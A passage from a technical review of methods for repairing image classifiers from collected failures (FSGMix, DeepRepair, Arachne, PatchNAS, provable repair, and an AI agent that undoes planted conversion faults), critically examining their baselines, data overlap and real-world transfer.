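Plain fine-tuning, however, may have had an unfair disadvantage. Ren and colleagues list a single set of training settings, with an initial learning rate of 0.1 and 100 passes through the data. Hendrycks and colleagues used the same rate and number of passes to train a WideResNet from scratch. If the repairs used these settings too, plain fine-tuning was close to training a new network on only 1,000 pictures, and a much lower learning rate might have done better than 13.7%. The result still shows that naive fine-tuning can go badly wrong, but it is weak evidence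 about how well fine-tuning can work.

To test whether the repair carries over to other kinds of failure, Ren and colleagues generated three more random degradations and ran the repaired networks on them. The Gaussian mixture version scored between 21.9% and 22.5% after training on failures only, and between 18.9% and 23.1% with the training set added. The version with one fixed recipe fell to around 10%, the level of guessing. Sampling from a spread of recipes seems to matter more for new degradations than for the original one. But the comparison omits AugMix and plain fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether learning from the failures helped at all here. AugMix also samples varied blends and might have done just as well.

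Ren and colleagues don't report clean accuracy for any of these networks, so nobody can tell how many correct answers the repairs destroyed.

### DeepRepair copies the look of the failures

Yu and colleagues, five of whom had also worked on FSGMix, replaced the fixed set of operations with style transfer in DeepRepair. Style transfer changes a picture's colours and textures to match another's while keeping its content. The failures provide the styles and the training pictures provide the content. If the failures are foggy pictures, a clear training picture of a frog becomes a foggy one and keeps the label "frog".

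The method first groups similar failures into clusters. It then samples failures from the clusters and transfers their style to a training image. It mixes the restyled versions with the original, much as AugMix mixes its chains, and fine-tunes the network with a loss like AugMix's, which combines a classification term and a consistency term. Together, these steps make up the rule T in the repair formula.

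The network never trains on the failures themselves, so it can't memorise them. The restyled pictures also have the class balance of the training set. Even if every collected failure were a hazy cat, DeepRepair would add haze to dogs and trucks as well, which removes the misleading link between haze and cats. The style references don't have to be failures, because a hazy picture that the network classified correctly shows what haze looks like just as well as one it got wrong.

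Yu and colleagues tested DeepRepair on their CIFAR-10-C failures with three network designs: AllConvNet, DenseNet and WideResNet. Averaging their results over the 15 corruptions gives the following accuracy on held-out failures:

| Network | FSGMix | AugMix | DeepRepair | Corruptions where DeepRepair beats AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConvNet | 14.3% | 38.6% | 55.2% | 15 of 15 |
| DenseNet | 13.0% | 56.9% | 63.7% | 14 of 15 |
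| WideResNet | 11.9% | 69.7% | 69.8% | 6 of 15 |

DeepRepair has a large advantage over AugMix on AllConvNet. Under Gaussian noise, it corrects 55.2% of the held-out failures, compared with 36.2% for AugMix. Before accounting for regressions, these repairs would add roughly 31 and 20 points, respectively, to accuracy over all the noisy images.

On WideResNet the advantage disappears. DeepRepair is slightly ahead under Gaussian noise, at 67.8% against 65.6%, and behind on defocus blur, at 75.0% against 79.4%. The pattern across corruptions roughly fits Mintun and colleagues' explanation for AugMix's success. AugMix leads on defocus, motion and zoom blur, which its shifted and blended copies resemble, but its lead exceeds one point only on defocus blur. DeepRepair leads on snow, frost and fog by 2.5 to 5 points. AugMix has no operation that looks much like weather, so sample failures should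 help most on these corruptions.

In the 2021 journal version of the paper, Yu and colleagues report an average of 62.88% over the three image networks. They also repaired two recurrent networks, which process their input as a sequence, but the average for those was only 39.02%.

Yu and colleagues report that none of the repairs lowered clean accuracy and that DenseNet and WideResNet became much more accurate on clean pictures. Those gains are good for an operator but a little suspicious as evidence, because a well-trained network has little room to improve on clean CIFAR-10. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained the same two designs with AugMix, clean error fell by less than one point, to 4.9% in both cases. Yu and colleagues' starting networks may have needed more training, in which case almost any further training with augmentation would have corrected some of their failures. The rise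 in clean accuracy also doesn't show how many regressions the repairs caused.

AllConvNets repaired for one corruption also became more accurate on the failures from the others. The gains were similar to those on the corruption they were repaired for, and larger than with any baseline. This is useful to an operator, since conditions in use rarely stay within one category. But it weakens the claim that the method works by learning a specific failure pattern. If restyling training images with foggy failures also repairs failures on noisy images, the benefit may come largely from varying the style of the training images, and much less from the particular style used.

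Clustering brings a modest gain. Yu and colleagues compared the full method with a version that picks its style references at random from all the failures. Clustering gave the higher score in 33 of the 45 combinations of network and corruption, and raised the average from 60.8% to 62.9%. Two combinations account for more than a third of the total gain. Without clustering, DenseNet scored 43.9% on Gaussian noise and WideResNet scored 50.8% on shot noise, each about 18 points lower than with it. The two noises look much alike, yet DenseNet without clustering did well on shot noise and WideResNet did reasonably well on Gaussian noise. The two low scores therefore look more like bad training runs than a real effect of random sampling. Without them, the average gain is about 1.4 points.

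Clustering is hard to judge in this setting, though, because every repair set contained a single corruption. The images differed in severity and in the sort of photograph, but there were no distinct failure patterns for the clusters to separate. Clustering might help more with a clinic's mixed error tickets, where a rare fault could otherwise get lost among common ones.

### Weak baselines and missing controls

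FSGMix does surprisingly badly in DeepRepair's tables, scoring between 6.2% and 19.4%, not far from guessing. In its own paper, FSGMix had matched AugMix on a WideResNet with the training set available, at 27.2% against 26.3%. In DeepRepair's tests on the same type of network, it averages 11.9% against AugMix's 69.7%.

The new corruptions explain some of this. FSGMix can't produce fog or noise from autocontrast, rotation and solarising, and for many foggy failures there may be no combination of these operations that makes the network answer correctly. But AugMix can't produce noise either, and FSGMix is essentially AugMix with fewer operations and a different way of choosing the proportions. It is hard to see how those differences alone could account for 58 points. It seems more likely that the two baselines used the training set differently. Unfamiliarity with the method can't be the reason,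 since the two papers share five authors. Either way, DeepRepair's huge lead over FSGMix is weak evidence about the value of copying styles.

The AugMix baseline may also be weak, at least on AllConvNet. In the experiments of Hendrycks and colleagues, AugMix lowered AllConvNet's error on CIFAR-10-C from 30.8% to 15.0%, a cut of 51%. The AugMix network must therefore have correctly classified at least 51% of the images that the standard network got wrong, and more if it made any new errors. In DeepRepair's tables, AugMix's best score for AllConvNet on any corruption is 48.1%, and its average is 38.6%. The experiments differ, since Hendrycks and colleagues trained new networks from scratch, and retraining alone would correct some errors. Still, an AugMix figure of 51% or more would nearly close the gap to DeepRepair's 55.2%. On WideResNet, the AugMix baseline exceeds the minimum implied by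 the same kind of calculation, and DeepRepair has no average lead.

The augmentation baselines may have been weak partly because they trained directly on the failures in the repair set, whereas DeepRepair used only the failures' style. Training on failures can teach shortcuts, as the cat and dog example showed. AugMix without the failures would have been a useful comparison, particularly because it takes the least work for an operator, who would not have to collect anything.

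A more important control is style transfer with references unrelated to the failures. Hendrycks and colleagues included something close to it in their ImageNet experiments. Training on Stylized ImageNet, which includes pictures repainted in the style of paintings, reduced the average corruption error from 80.6 to 73.3, on a scale where the older network AlexNet scores 100. It also raised clean error from 23.9% to 27.2%. AugMix alone had a corruption error of 68.4, and adding Stylized ImageNet lowered it to 64.9. So repainting training pictures helps against noise and blur even when the styles come from art. DeepRepair is similar to that combination, but it takes its styles from failures instead of paintings. Without a version of DeepRepair that uses paintings, or failures from the wrong corruption, it is unclear how much of its gain comes from the collected failures. The good transfer between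 corruptions suggests that much of the gain comes from something else.

Applying the true corruption program to the training pictures would also have shown whether 55% on AllConvNet is close to the best possible result or far below it. An operator couldn't do this with real failures, but it is possible in a simulation.

### Shared photographs and selection on test data

In DeepRepair's experiments, copies of one photograph at different severities can appear in both the repair set and the held-out failures. How often this happens depends on the type of corruption. Under Gaussian noise, AllConvNet failed on 28,218 of the 50,000 pictures, and 1,000 of those failures went into the repair set. Between about 6% and 13% of the held-out failures show a photograph that is also in the repair set, depending on how the failures are spread over the photographs, which is too few to change the broad result.

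For brightness, the overlap is probably much greater. AllConvNet failed on only 4,614 of those pictures, so the repair set includes more than a fifth of them. The network also misclassifies about 700 photographs when they are clean. If these fail at all five brightness levels, they make up roughly 3,500 of the 4,614 failures. For each held-out copy of such a photograph, there is a 62% chance that at least one of the other four copies is in the repair set. These failures aren't really caused by brightness either, since the network misclassifies the same photographs when they are clean, so brightening the training images doesn't address the cause.

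A method that trains directly on the failures could benefit from the overlap by memorising photographs. Cutout, a baseline that blanks out a random patch of each training picture, has its highest score on brightness for all three networks, at 26%, 40% and 39%. Memorisation would explain that, but so would churn, since many of the photographs may be borderline cases that any retraining could reclassify. DeepRepair gains little from the overlap because it never learns the labels of its style references. If the overlap has any effect, it therefore makes the baselines look better, so it can't explain DeepRepair's lead.

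FSGMix's main experiment doesn't have this problem, because it uses only one degraded copy of each photograph. Its tests on the three other degradations do have it, because they reuse the same photographs.

Both papers also used test accuracy to choose a network. Ren and colleagues saved the version with the highest test accuracy, which favours versions that score well by chance and raises the reported scores. All their methods benefited from this, so the ranking is more reliable than the absolute numbers. But FSGMix's lead with the training set is only 0.9 points, and a small difference in how much each method benefited could erase it. On a test set of 2,000 failures, for example, a score near 27% has a standard error of about one point.

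Yu and colleagues chose their starting networks by test accuracy, which tends to overstate the original network's clean accuracy and makes it slightly harder for a repair to match. A more serious problem is that they stopped each repair according to a "validation loss" without explaining which images it was computed on. If those images overlapped with the held-out failures, the scores are too high. You and colleagues, who criticise both papers for their use of test data, later retested both methods.

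### From simulated corruption to real weather

Even with perfect baselines and clean splits, these experiments would still use small images corrupted by software. There is some evidence on how far such results carry over to real conditions, but it is mixed.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. For natural shifts, they used unmodified pictures, such as a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, objects photographed in unusual settings, and neighbouring video frames. Because more accurate models usually do better on shifted pictures too, the researchers measured how far each model's accuracy on those pictures exceeded what its accuracy on the standard test set predicted. By that measure, models that were robust to simulated corruption often had little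 or no robustness to natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the main thing that helped, though not in every case.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They studied models that label every pixel of a street scene, comparing each model's performance on simulated corruptions with its performance on photographs taken in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. Averaged over all the corruptions, the correlation was 0.759. For individual conditions it varied a great deal:

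| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The two studies disagree less than it seems. Most of Taori and colleagues' natural shifts involve different objects, viewpoints and ways of collecting pictures, which noise and blur don't imitate. Agnihotri and colleagues looked at weather and light, which the corruptions are meant to imitate. They also correlated raw performance, without subtracting what a model's ordinary accuracy predicts. This probably makes the relationship look stronger, because a better model tends to score higher on both corrupted and naturally shifted pictures.

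The poor result for fog is the most awkward one for repair, because fog is one of the conditions where DeepRepair beats AugMix on WideResNet, by five points. A model's performance on simulated fog is a poor predictor of its performance on real fog, and performance on simulated frost is a better one. Real fog thickens with distance, so a nearby car may be sharp while the one behind it has almost vanished. A style transfer program that treats the whole picture the same way may not reproduce this, even when its references are photographs of real fog.

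Correlations between models are only indirect evidence about repairs. An operator using DeepRepair would take the style from real failures, which the experiment replaces with simulated corruption. The CIFAR-10-C results do show that 1,000 examples of a uniform, low-level change are enough to make training images that correct many unseen failures of the same kind without reducing accuracy on clean images. I expect this to hold where the real fault is about as uniform as the simulated one, such as a new scanner that adds grain to every image or a camera with a scratched lens.

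Many failure patterns involve the contents of a picture, as when a network misses cows on beaches. Giving training pictures the colours and textures of a beach does not imitate this failure, because the cows are still in fields. Imitating it requires generating new scenes, which later researchers have tried with diffusion models, programs that produce pictures from written descriptions. None of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C changes the scene, so the benchmark cannot be used to test repairs of such failures.

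## Experiments that change few weights or add a separate corrective network

FSGMix and DeepRepair alter the training images and then fine-tune every weight. Other methods limit what the repair can change. Some search for new values for about a dozen weights, some rebuild one part of the network, and some leave the original network unchanged and attach a small one that corrects it. A more limited repair has less room to memorise the failures and fewer ways to break what already worked, but it may also be unable to correct much.

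### Arachne searches for new values for a few weights

*Arachne* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) borrows an approach from automatic program repair, in which software finds suspicious lines of a program and tries replacements until the tests pass. The method, also called Arachne, needs two sets of labelled pictures, those the network gets wrong and those it gets right.

Arachne first locates the weights to change, using two measurements. The gradient loss is how fast the loss changes when the weight changes. The forward impact is how much the weight contributes to the output:

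forward impact of w_ij = (o_i w_ij / Σ_l o_l w_lj) × ∂O/∂o_j

Here w_ij is the weight from neuron i to neuron j, o_i is neuron i's output, and O is the network's output. The fraction is the weight's share of the total input to neuron j, and the last factor is neuron j's effect on the network's output. Arachne takes both measurements on the failures and on the correct pictures, then divides each measurement's value on the failures by one plus its value on the correct pictures. A high ratio marks a weight that matters more for failures than for successes. The method keeps every weight that no other weight beats on both ratios, which averaged between 8 and 14 weights in the main experiments.

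It then searches for new values by differential evolution. The search keeps 100 candidate patches, each a list of new values for the chosen weights. It makes a new candidate by adding a scaled difference between two candidates to a third, and keeps the result if it is at least as good as the one it would replace. To compare candidates, it uses this formula:

fitness = Σ score(correct pictures) + α × Σ score(failures)

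An image scores 1 if the patched network classifies it correctly and 1/(loss + 1) if not. The factor α, normally 10, sets how much the failures count.

The limit of 1 removes one cause of trouble in the cat and dog example. Fine-tuning kept raising the haze weight after the classifier got the hazy cats right, because the loss could still fall. With Arachne, raising the weight further doesn't improve fitness, but it may not reduce it either. If the correct pictures are all clear and the search changes only the haze weight, every value above 0.1 has the same fitness, including values above 0.5, where the classifier gets hazy dogs wrong, so the operator still has to supply hazy dogs.

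To test the first step, Sohn and colleagues altered one weight in a trained network and checked how highly Arachne ranked it. Their measure was ROC-AUC, here the probability that the altered weight ranks above a randomly chosen other weight. Random ranking would score 0.5, and Arachne scored above 0.99 on all three datasets. Ordinary mistakes are harder to locate because they usually involve many weights.

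The repairs did much less well on randomly chosen failures. Using small networks for CIFAR-10, pictures of clothing and German traffic signs, Sohn and colleagues took a random tenth of each network's test failures as the repair set. On average, Arachne corrected 10.8%, 8.7% and 13.0% of them, respectively. The search was allowed to learn from these failures but hardly fitted them, so it clearly wasn't memorising them.

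The damage on CIFAR-10 is less clear, because the share of originally correct answers that became wrong is 0.3% in the results summary but 3.1% in the table. Only 3.1% fits the reported net loss of about 14 correct answers in 10,000. The repair therefore corrected the answers for about 2% of all test images and made slightly more than 2% wrong.

Arachne works better on one specific confusion. For cats that the CIFAR-10 network called dogs, it corrected 83% of the failures in the half of the test set used for repair and 71% of those in the other half. The gap is small, as one would hope when a repair changes only a handful of weights. But with α at 10, accuracy on cats rose by 40 points while accuracy on dogs fell by 37. The patch mostly made the network more likely to answer "cat". The held-out failures of this type are all cats, so that shift raises the repair rate on them, and the rate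 does not measure the harm to dogs. With α at 1, Arachne repaired and broke far less, with changes of 5.7% for cats and 3.8% for dogs.

Sohn and colleagues give the example of a stop sign mistaken for a 60 km/h limit, which is more dangerous than a mistake about parking. An operator may sometimes accept some false stops to make the network miss fewer stop signs. This could be worthwhile, provided the operator has measured how many false stops result.

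Across five networks and three common confusions each, Arachne corrected 61.3% of the unseen failures of the targeted type. Apricot, an earlier method that alternates weight adjustments with further training, corrected 10.2%. The comparison favours Arachne, because Apricot is designed to improve overall accuracy, and because Sohn and colleagues cut Apricot's extra training from 20 passes through the data to five to save time.

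*Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), the first version of the work, compares Arachne with ordinary retraining. Each repair used five failures of one type and 200 correctly classified pictures. For birds that a CIFAR-10 network mistook for deer, retraining corrected 75% of the failures and Arachne 44%. But in 80% of runs, Arachne corrected at least one failure without causing any of the 200 other pictures to be misclassified, compared with 20% for retraining. Retraining also raised overall accuracy, but this is weak evidence in its favour because the experimenters had deliberately stopped the original training early.

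Later work has tried to reduce the breakage. *NeuRecover* (2022), for example, uses the network's training history to guide the search. Arachne has also been retested alongside other methods by You and colleagues.

### Predicting which answers will change

Ishimoto, Matsui and colleagues (2023), in *An Initial Analysis of Repair and Side-effect Prediction for Neural Networks*, studied whether one can predict what Arachne will fix and break. They used Arachne to repair three common confusions in each of three datasets, producing nine repaired networks. They then trained simple predictors on four values from the original network's output for each image: the spread of probability over the classes, the gap between the two most likely classes, the probability of the correct class, and the loss.

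The average ROC-AUC was 0.931 for predicting which correct answers would break and 0.768 for predicting which failures the repair would correct. The network had been unsure about most of the answers that broke and confident about most of the failures that the repair did not correct.

This makes sense if a small change in the weights mainly changes the answers for pictures that were already near the boundary between two classes. Operators who choose pictures for review by low confidence are least likely to collect confident mistakes, which are also the hardest for Arachne to correct. The result also gives these operators a reason to watch the correct but uncertain answers most closely after a repair.

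Operators want predictions for repairs that nobody has made yet, and the scores may be lower for those. Ishimoto and colleagues pooled pictures from the nine repairs before splitting them into training and test data, so the training data included other pictures from the same repairs as the test data.

### ArchRepair rebuilds one block

Sohn and colleagues don't expect Arachne to help when the problem is the network's architecture, meaning the operations it performs and how they connect. For this case, *ArchRepair* (2021) locates the block (a group of neighbouring layers) that seems most responsible for the failures, then jointly searches for a new architecture and new weights for that block.

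Replacing one block allows a much wider range of corrections than changing a dozen weights, while the rest of the network keeps its structure. Confining the repair to that block limits where the changes happen, but a later layer can still process the new block's output incorrectly.

### PatchNAS corrects the features of a frozen network

Fang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *PatchNAS*, leave all the original weights alone. They add a small network, the patch, and a gate that decides which pictures should go through it. Convolutional networks usually consist of several stages, each of which turns the previous stage's features into more abstract ones. PatchNAS works on these stages as follows:

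1. It attaches a probe to each stage. A probe is a small classifier that tries to name the object from that stage's features alone, and it learns from the original training pictures.
2. For each failure, it uses the probes to calculate the Fisher information of every stage. This is the quantity that elastic weight consolidation uses to find the weights it should protect. PatchNAS uses it to find the stage to correct, on the assumption that the stage with the highest value is the faulty one.
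3. It trains the gate to predict these values from the features, using equal numbers of failures and normal pictures. In use, the gate needs no label. If the predicted values add up to more than a set threshold, the picture goes through the patch at the stage with the highest prediction.
4. It searches for a suitable architecture for the patch. The candidates combine simple operations, such as small convolutions and pooling, and practise on unlabelled pictures from deployment with tasks that supply their own answers, such as working out how far a picture has been rotated. PatchNAS samples 200 candidates and keeps the best.
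5. It trains the chosen patch on the labelled failures and on the training pictures that trip the gate.

The patch receives the same input as the faulty stage, and the network adds the two outputs together:

corrected features = stage(M) + patch(M)

M stands for the features that enter the stage. If the patch's output is zero, the network behaves exactly as before.

Fang and colleagues tested the method on all 15 standard corruptions. They used 100 labelled failures per repair on CIFAR-10 and 2,000 on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. The average accuracy on held-out failures was:

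| Network and dataset | AugMix | DeepRepair | PatchNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 26.1% | 31.2% | 37.4% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 24.2% | 31.9% | 35.1% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 25.6% | 32.2% | 34.4% |
| MobileNetV2, Tiny-ImageNet | 21.2% | not tested | 23.3% |

PatchNAS has the best average on every network, but its lead varies a lot by corruption. On WideResNet under Gaussian noise, it corrected 56.7% of failures, compared with 40.1% for DeepRepair. On AllConvNet under brightness corruption, it came last, at 15.4%. The network misclassifies many of the brightness failures even when the images are clean, so there may be little for the gate to detect or the patch to undo.

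PatchNAS's lead is also less consistent when the failures have mixed causes, as a clinic's error tickets do. With all 15 corruptions together, PatchNAS corrected 36.9% of held-out failures on AllConvNet, ahead of AugMix at 31.1%. On WideResNet it fell behind, at 30.3% against 34.6%, and on DenseNet it was level with FSGMix.

All these scores are much lower than in DeepRepair's own experiments, where DeepRepair and AugMix both corrected about 70% of WideResNet's failures. The reason may be that Fang and colleagues started from better-trained networks, which left fewer easy mistakes to correct. That would fit the suspicion that some of DeepRepair's gains came from further training alone. It is also a likelier explanation than having 100 failures instead of 1,000, which can't account for AugMix's lower score because AugMix's alterations don't depend on the failures.

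The AugMix baseline still looks weak. The results of Hendrycks and colleagues imply that a WideResNet trained with AugMix from scratch corrects at least 58% of the standard network's failures, and PatchNAS doesn't reach that on any single corruption with this type of network. An operator with the resources to train a new network might therefore do better with AugMix, without collecting any failures. PatchNAS is more attractive when retraining is impractical. It repaired most of the networks within about ten minutes, and the probes, gate and patch together were 8% to 23% of the original network's size.

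It is also unclear how much the search for the faulty stage contributes, because the experiments do not include a version that always patches the same stage.

### When the gate makes a mistake

Freezing the original weights doesn't guarantee that the original answers stay the same. If the gate flags a picture that the network would have got right, the patch changes the features, and the answer may become wrong. If the gate misses a failure, the network gives the same wrong answer as before.

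The accuracy identity shows how these mistakes add up. Let E be the original error rate. The gate flags a share h of the failures, and the patch corrects a share c of those. The gate also flags a share a of the originally correct pictures, and the patch spoils a share b of those. Then:

change in accuracy = E × h × c − (1 − E) × a × b

The first term is the gain from repaired failures and the second is the negative flip rate. The gate sets an upper limit on both, because the patch can correct or spoil answers only on the inputs the gate sends to it.

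Fang and colleagues trained the AllConvNet patch on 2,847 pictures, made up of the 100 failures and the training pictures that tripped the gate, so about 5.5% of the 50,000 clean training pictures tripped it. Suppose the same share of correctly classified pictures trips the gate in use, on a network that is 95% accurate. If the gate catches 90% of failures and the patch corrects 40% of those, accuracy rises by 1.8 percentage points. If the patch also spoils 30% of the correct answers it receives, the loss is about 1.6 points, which leaves a net gain of about 0.2 points.

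If the original error rate on badly corrupted pictures were 50%, the same patch would gain 18 points. It would lose only 3 points even if the gate flagged 20% of the correct pictures. A gate is therefore most useful where failures are common, and an operator who knows when bad conditions occur could switch the patch on only then.

The gate separates failures from other corrupted pictures well but far from perfectly. Its ROC-AUC was mostly above 0.9, with a low of 0.8 for AllConvNet under the brightness corruption. Training the patch on clean pictures that the gate wrongly flags should reduce the damage from false alarms. But Fang and colleagues report accuracy on clean and corrupted pictures combined, which could rise even if accuracy on clean pictures fell.

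*DeepPatch* (2023) keeps the original network and retrains a copy on corrupted pictures, without the original training data. An extra classifier, called the arbiter, sorts each incoming picture as clean or corrupted. Clean pictures go to the original network and corrupted ones to the retrained copy. In tests on 15 types of corruption and four network designs, this did better than three baselines in most cases.

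The arbiter checks for corruption, while the gate in PatchNAS checks for likely mistakes. In the cat and dog example, an accurate arbiter would send clear dogs to the old classifier, which gets them right however much the new one has forgotten. But it would send every hazy dog to the new classifier, which would get them wrong if it had been trained only on hazy cats, even though the old one got them right. An arbiter can prevent forgetting on clean pictures, but it can't remove a shortcut that the new classifier has learned.

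### An AI agent that looks for the cause

All these methods start from the failures and change the network until it gets more of them right. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied faults that call for a different approach. A network that worked well when it was released can go wrong when someone moves it to a new system. For example, the new software may supply the colour channels in reverse order, or a conversion program may store some weights in the wrong arrangement. The network still runs and gives plausible answers, but more of them are wrong.

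The researchers planted such faults in image models and gave each model to an AI agent based on the language model Claude Opus 5.5. The agent could read all the weights and run the model up to 50 times on small pools of pictures, some with labels. It couldn't use gradients or see the original weights. It had to name the fault and undo it by editing the weights. It could change any number of them, but it had to justify the edit by a specific diagnosis, which made the edit narrow in another sense.

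In the first round, the agent knew that a fault existed. Li and colleagues measured recovery, the share of the lost accuracy that a repair restores. A recovery of 1 restores the original accuracy, 0 means no change, and a negative number means that the repair made things worse. They counted a model as repaired at 0.8 or more. The agent repaired 41 of 42 models. The medians below compare it with fine-tuning all the weights on 500 labelled pictures:

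| Planted fault | ResNet-50, agent | ResNet-50, fine-tuning | Vision transformer, agent | Vision transformer, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour channels reversed | 1.00 | 0.18 | 1.00 | −0.61 |
| Noise written over some weights | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Picture turned into its negative | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Picture rotated by 90 degrees | 0.95 | 0.04 | 1.00 | −0.36 |
| Filters flipped | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | −0.62 |
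| Weights stored in the wrong axis order | 0.93 | 0.77 | 1.00 | −0.13 |
| Input channels of one layer shuffled | 1.00 | −0.20 | 0.86 | −0.36 |

For the first two faults, scripts the researchers had written beforehand did about as well as the agent. No script covered the other five faults, and fine-tuning did much worse than the agent in nine of those ten cases. The exception was the wrong axis order on ResNet-50.

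Fine-tuning was hard here because the classifiers distinguish 1,000 classes, and at least half the classes had no example among the 500 labelled pictures. More labels would probably have helped, but fine-tuning would still have to relearn from examples what the agent could often restore exactly. For example, once the agent knows that the colour channels are reversed, it can swap the matching weights in the first layer, which fixes the problem for every picture, including those from classes with no labelled examples.

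The second round was harder because the agent didn't know whether anything was wrong, some faults lowered accuracy by only a few points, and some models had two faults. The agent left all six fault-free models alone and repaired 14 of the 24 faulty ones. It declared four of the other faulty models healthy, all vision transformers that had lost between 1.4 and 2.6 points. With 500 labelled pictures, chance alone can move measured accuracy by about two points, so the agent could hardly detect such a loss from the labels.

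A second fault often went unnoticed when a larger one was present. When a model had both inverted colours and wrongly arranged weights, correcting the colours alone restored more than 90% of the lost accuracy. Li and colleagues counted those models as repaired even if the other fault remained. Fine-tuning did worst on the small faults. Its median recovery for two exchanged blocks in ResNet-50 was −2.05, meaning it lowered accuracy by about twice as much as the fault had.

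Much of the difference between the two models arises because ResNet-50 stores the average and spread of its internal signals from training. The agent could therefore look for the first layer where the current signals departed from the stored ones. The vision transformer stores nothing comparable. When Li and colleagues supplied such statistics, the agent repaired 8 of 12 faulty transformers and missed none, compared with 4 repaired and 4 missed without them.

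An agent isn't always necessary for this kind of diagnosis. After the main rounds, the researchers wrote a script that tested for the faults they now knew about. On models that outline or locate objects, the script repaired 30 of 48 and the agent repaired 33. On five new types of fault, the agent repaired all 15 models, while the unchanged script repaired 4. The researchers had chosen faults that the script didn't test for, and five more checks would have covered them. The agent's advantage is that nobody had to list the possible causes beforehand.

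Almost all the planted faults could be reversed exactly, unlike the effects of fog or ambiguous photographs. Still, they show a limit of learning from collected failures. When a conversion program flips a network's filters, the incoming pictures are normal. The failures have no fog or unusual background in common, so DeepRepair would have no style to copy, and a thousand more labelled mistakes would mostly confirm that accuracy had fallen. The evidence of the fault is in the network's weights and internal signals. If the original model is still available, Li and colleagues recommend first comparing its weights and outputs with those of the deployed copy, since this directly locates most conversion errors.

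## Mathematical guarantees for chosen inputs, and removal of harmful training data

The methods described so far don't guarantee that the repaired network will classify even the repair set correctly, so an operator has to test it. Arachne, for example, corrected only about a tenth of the random failures in its repair set. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) presents a method with a guarantee. If the method finishes, it returns either a network that classifies every picture in the repair set correctly or a proof that no change of the kind it makes to the chosen layer can achieve this.

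### Turning a repair into a linear program

Many image networks use ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero for a negative one. As long as the same neurons stay on, the network's output is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. Changing a weight alters that sum, but it can also switch neurons on or off, which leads to a different sum. An exact repair has to account for all these switches, which is NP-hard even for a single layer, so no known method does it quickly in general. According to Sotoudeh and Thakur, an earlier exact method could repair only three inputs after running for days.

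They avoid the switching by using two copies of the network. The first copy keeps its old weights and only determines which neurons are on. The second copy computes the answer, but its neurons follow the first copy's on-off pattern. Before the repair, both copies have the same weights, so the pair behaves exactly like the original network. The repair then changes one layer of the second copy. Because the on-off pattern can't move, the output changes in direct proportion to the weights:

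new output for x = old output for x + J(x) × Δ

Δ is the list of changes to the layer's weights, and J(x) is how much each output changes per unit change in each weight. The formula is exact here for changes of any size, whereas in an ordinary network it would be an approximation for small changes.

The network classifies x as a cat only if its score for "cat" exceeds its score for every other class. With ten classes, this gives nine inequalities per picture, all linear in Δ. Finding the smallest Δ that satisfies them is a linear program, a standard type of problem that commercial software solves efficiently. "Smallest" can mean the smallest sum of absolute changes or the smallest maximum change.

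Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with a toy network that has one input and one output. It gives −0.5 for the input 0.5 and −1 for the input 1.5, but the first output should be between −1 and −0.8 and the second between −0.2 and 0. Three of the four adjustable numbers in the first layer affect these outputs:

- new output for 0.5 = −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂
- new output for 1.5 = −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄

The solution with the smallest sum is Δ₂ = 0.6, Δ₃ ≈ 1.13 and Δ₄ = 0, which gives outputs of −0.8 and −0.2. Both outputs are at the edge of the permitted range, because moving them further inside it would take a larger change.

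### Why the guarantee doesn't cover unseen failures

The cat and dog classifier has only one layer, so the linear program works on it without a second copy. After a repair, the hazy cat's score is −0.1 + 0.2Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ_b, where Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ_b are the changes to the shape weight, the haze weight and the constant b. Raising the score to zero requires a change of 0.5 if only the shape weight changes, but 0.1 if only the haze weight or only b does. The smallest repair therefore uses the shortcut, as fine-tuning did.

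It does stop early. With the haze weight just over 0.1, the classifier labels the hazy cat correctly, and it still labels the hazy dog correctly, with a score of about −0.4. But a cat in slightly thicker haze, with a shape value of 0.1 instead of 0.2, scores about −0.1, so the classifier still calls it a dog. The operator could add a safety margin by requiring a score of at least 0.5 for the listed cat. That would correct the second cat too, but it would raise the haze weight to 0.6, where the classifier gets hazy dogs wrong.

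Memorising a photograph can be the smallest repair. Suppose again that the photograph of the hazy cat has its own speck of dust with a feature value of 3. Raising the speck's weight by just over 0.033 corrects the photograph. The guarantee holds and nothing breaks, but no other hazy cat benefits. With four such photographs, each with its own speck, the separate changes would add up to 0.133, so a shared change of 0.1 to the haze weight would be smaller. A larger repair set can therefore lead the linear program to a more general repair, though the guarantee doesn't require it.

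The guarantee also applies to wrong labels. If a third of the apparent failures are mislabeled, as in Qi and Wang's audit, the repaired network is certain to reproduce every wrong label. With fine-tuning, an operator can stop training before the network fits those labels. An operator who wants a guarantee should therefore check the labels in the repair set more carefully than usual.

### From single pictures to regions

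Sotoudeh and Thakur's method can also guarantee the right answer for infinitely many inputs at once. For example, blending a clear picture of a handwritten 7 with a foggy version of it in different proportions gives a line of pictures with every amount of fog in between. The operator may want the network to answer "7" for all of them.

Along that line, the network's neurons switch on or off at a limited number of places. The output changes linearly between neighbouring places, so if it satisfies the inequalities at both, it also satisfies them everywhere in between. The method finds these places, which Sotoudeh and Thakur call key points, and adds them to the linear program along with the ends of the line. The repair can't move them, because the first copy of the network controls the switching. For 100 lines of foggy digits, there were 16,024 key points.

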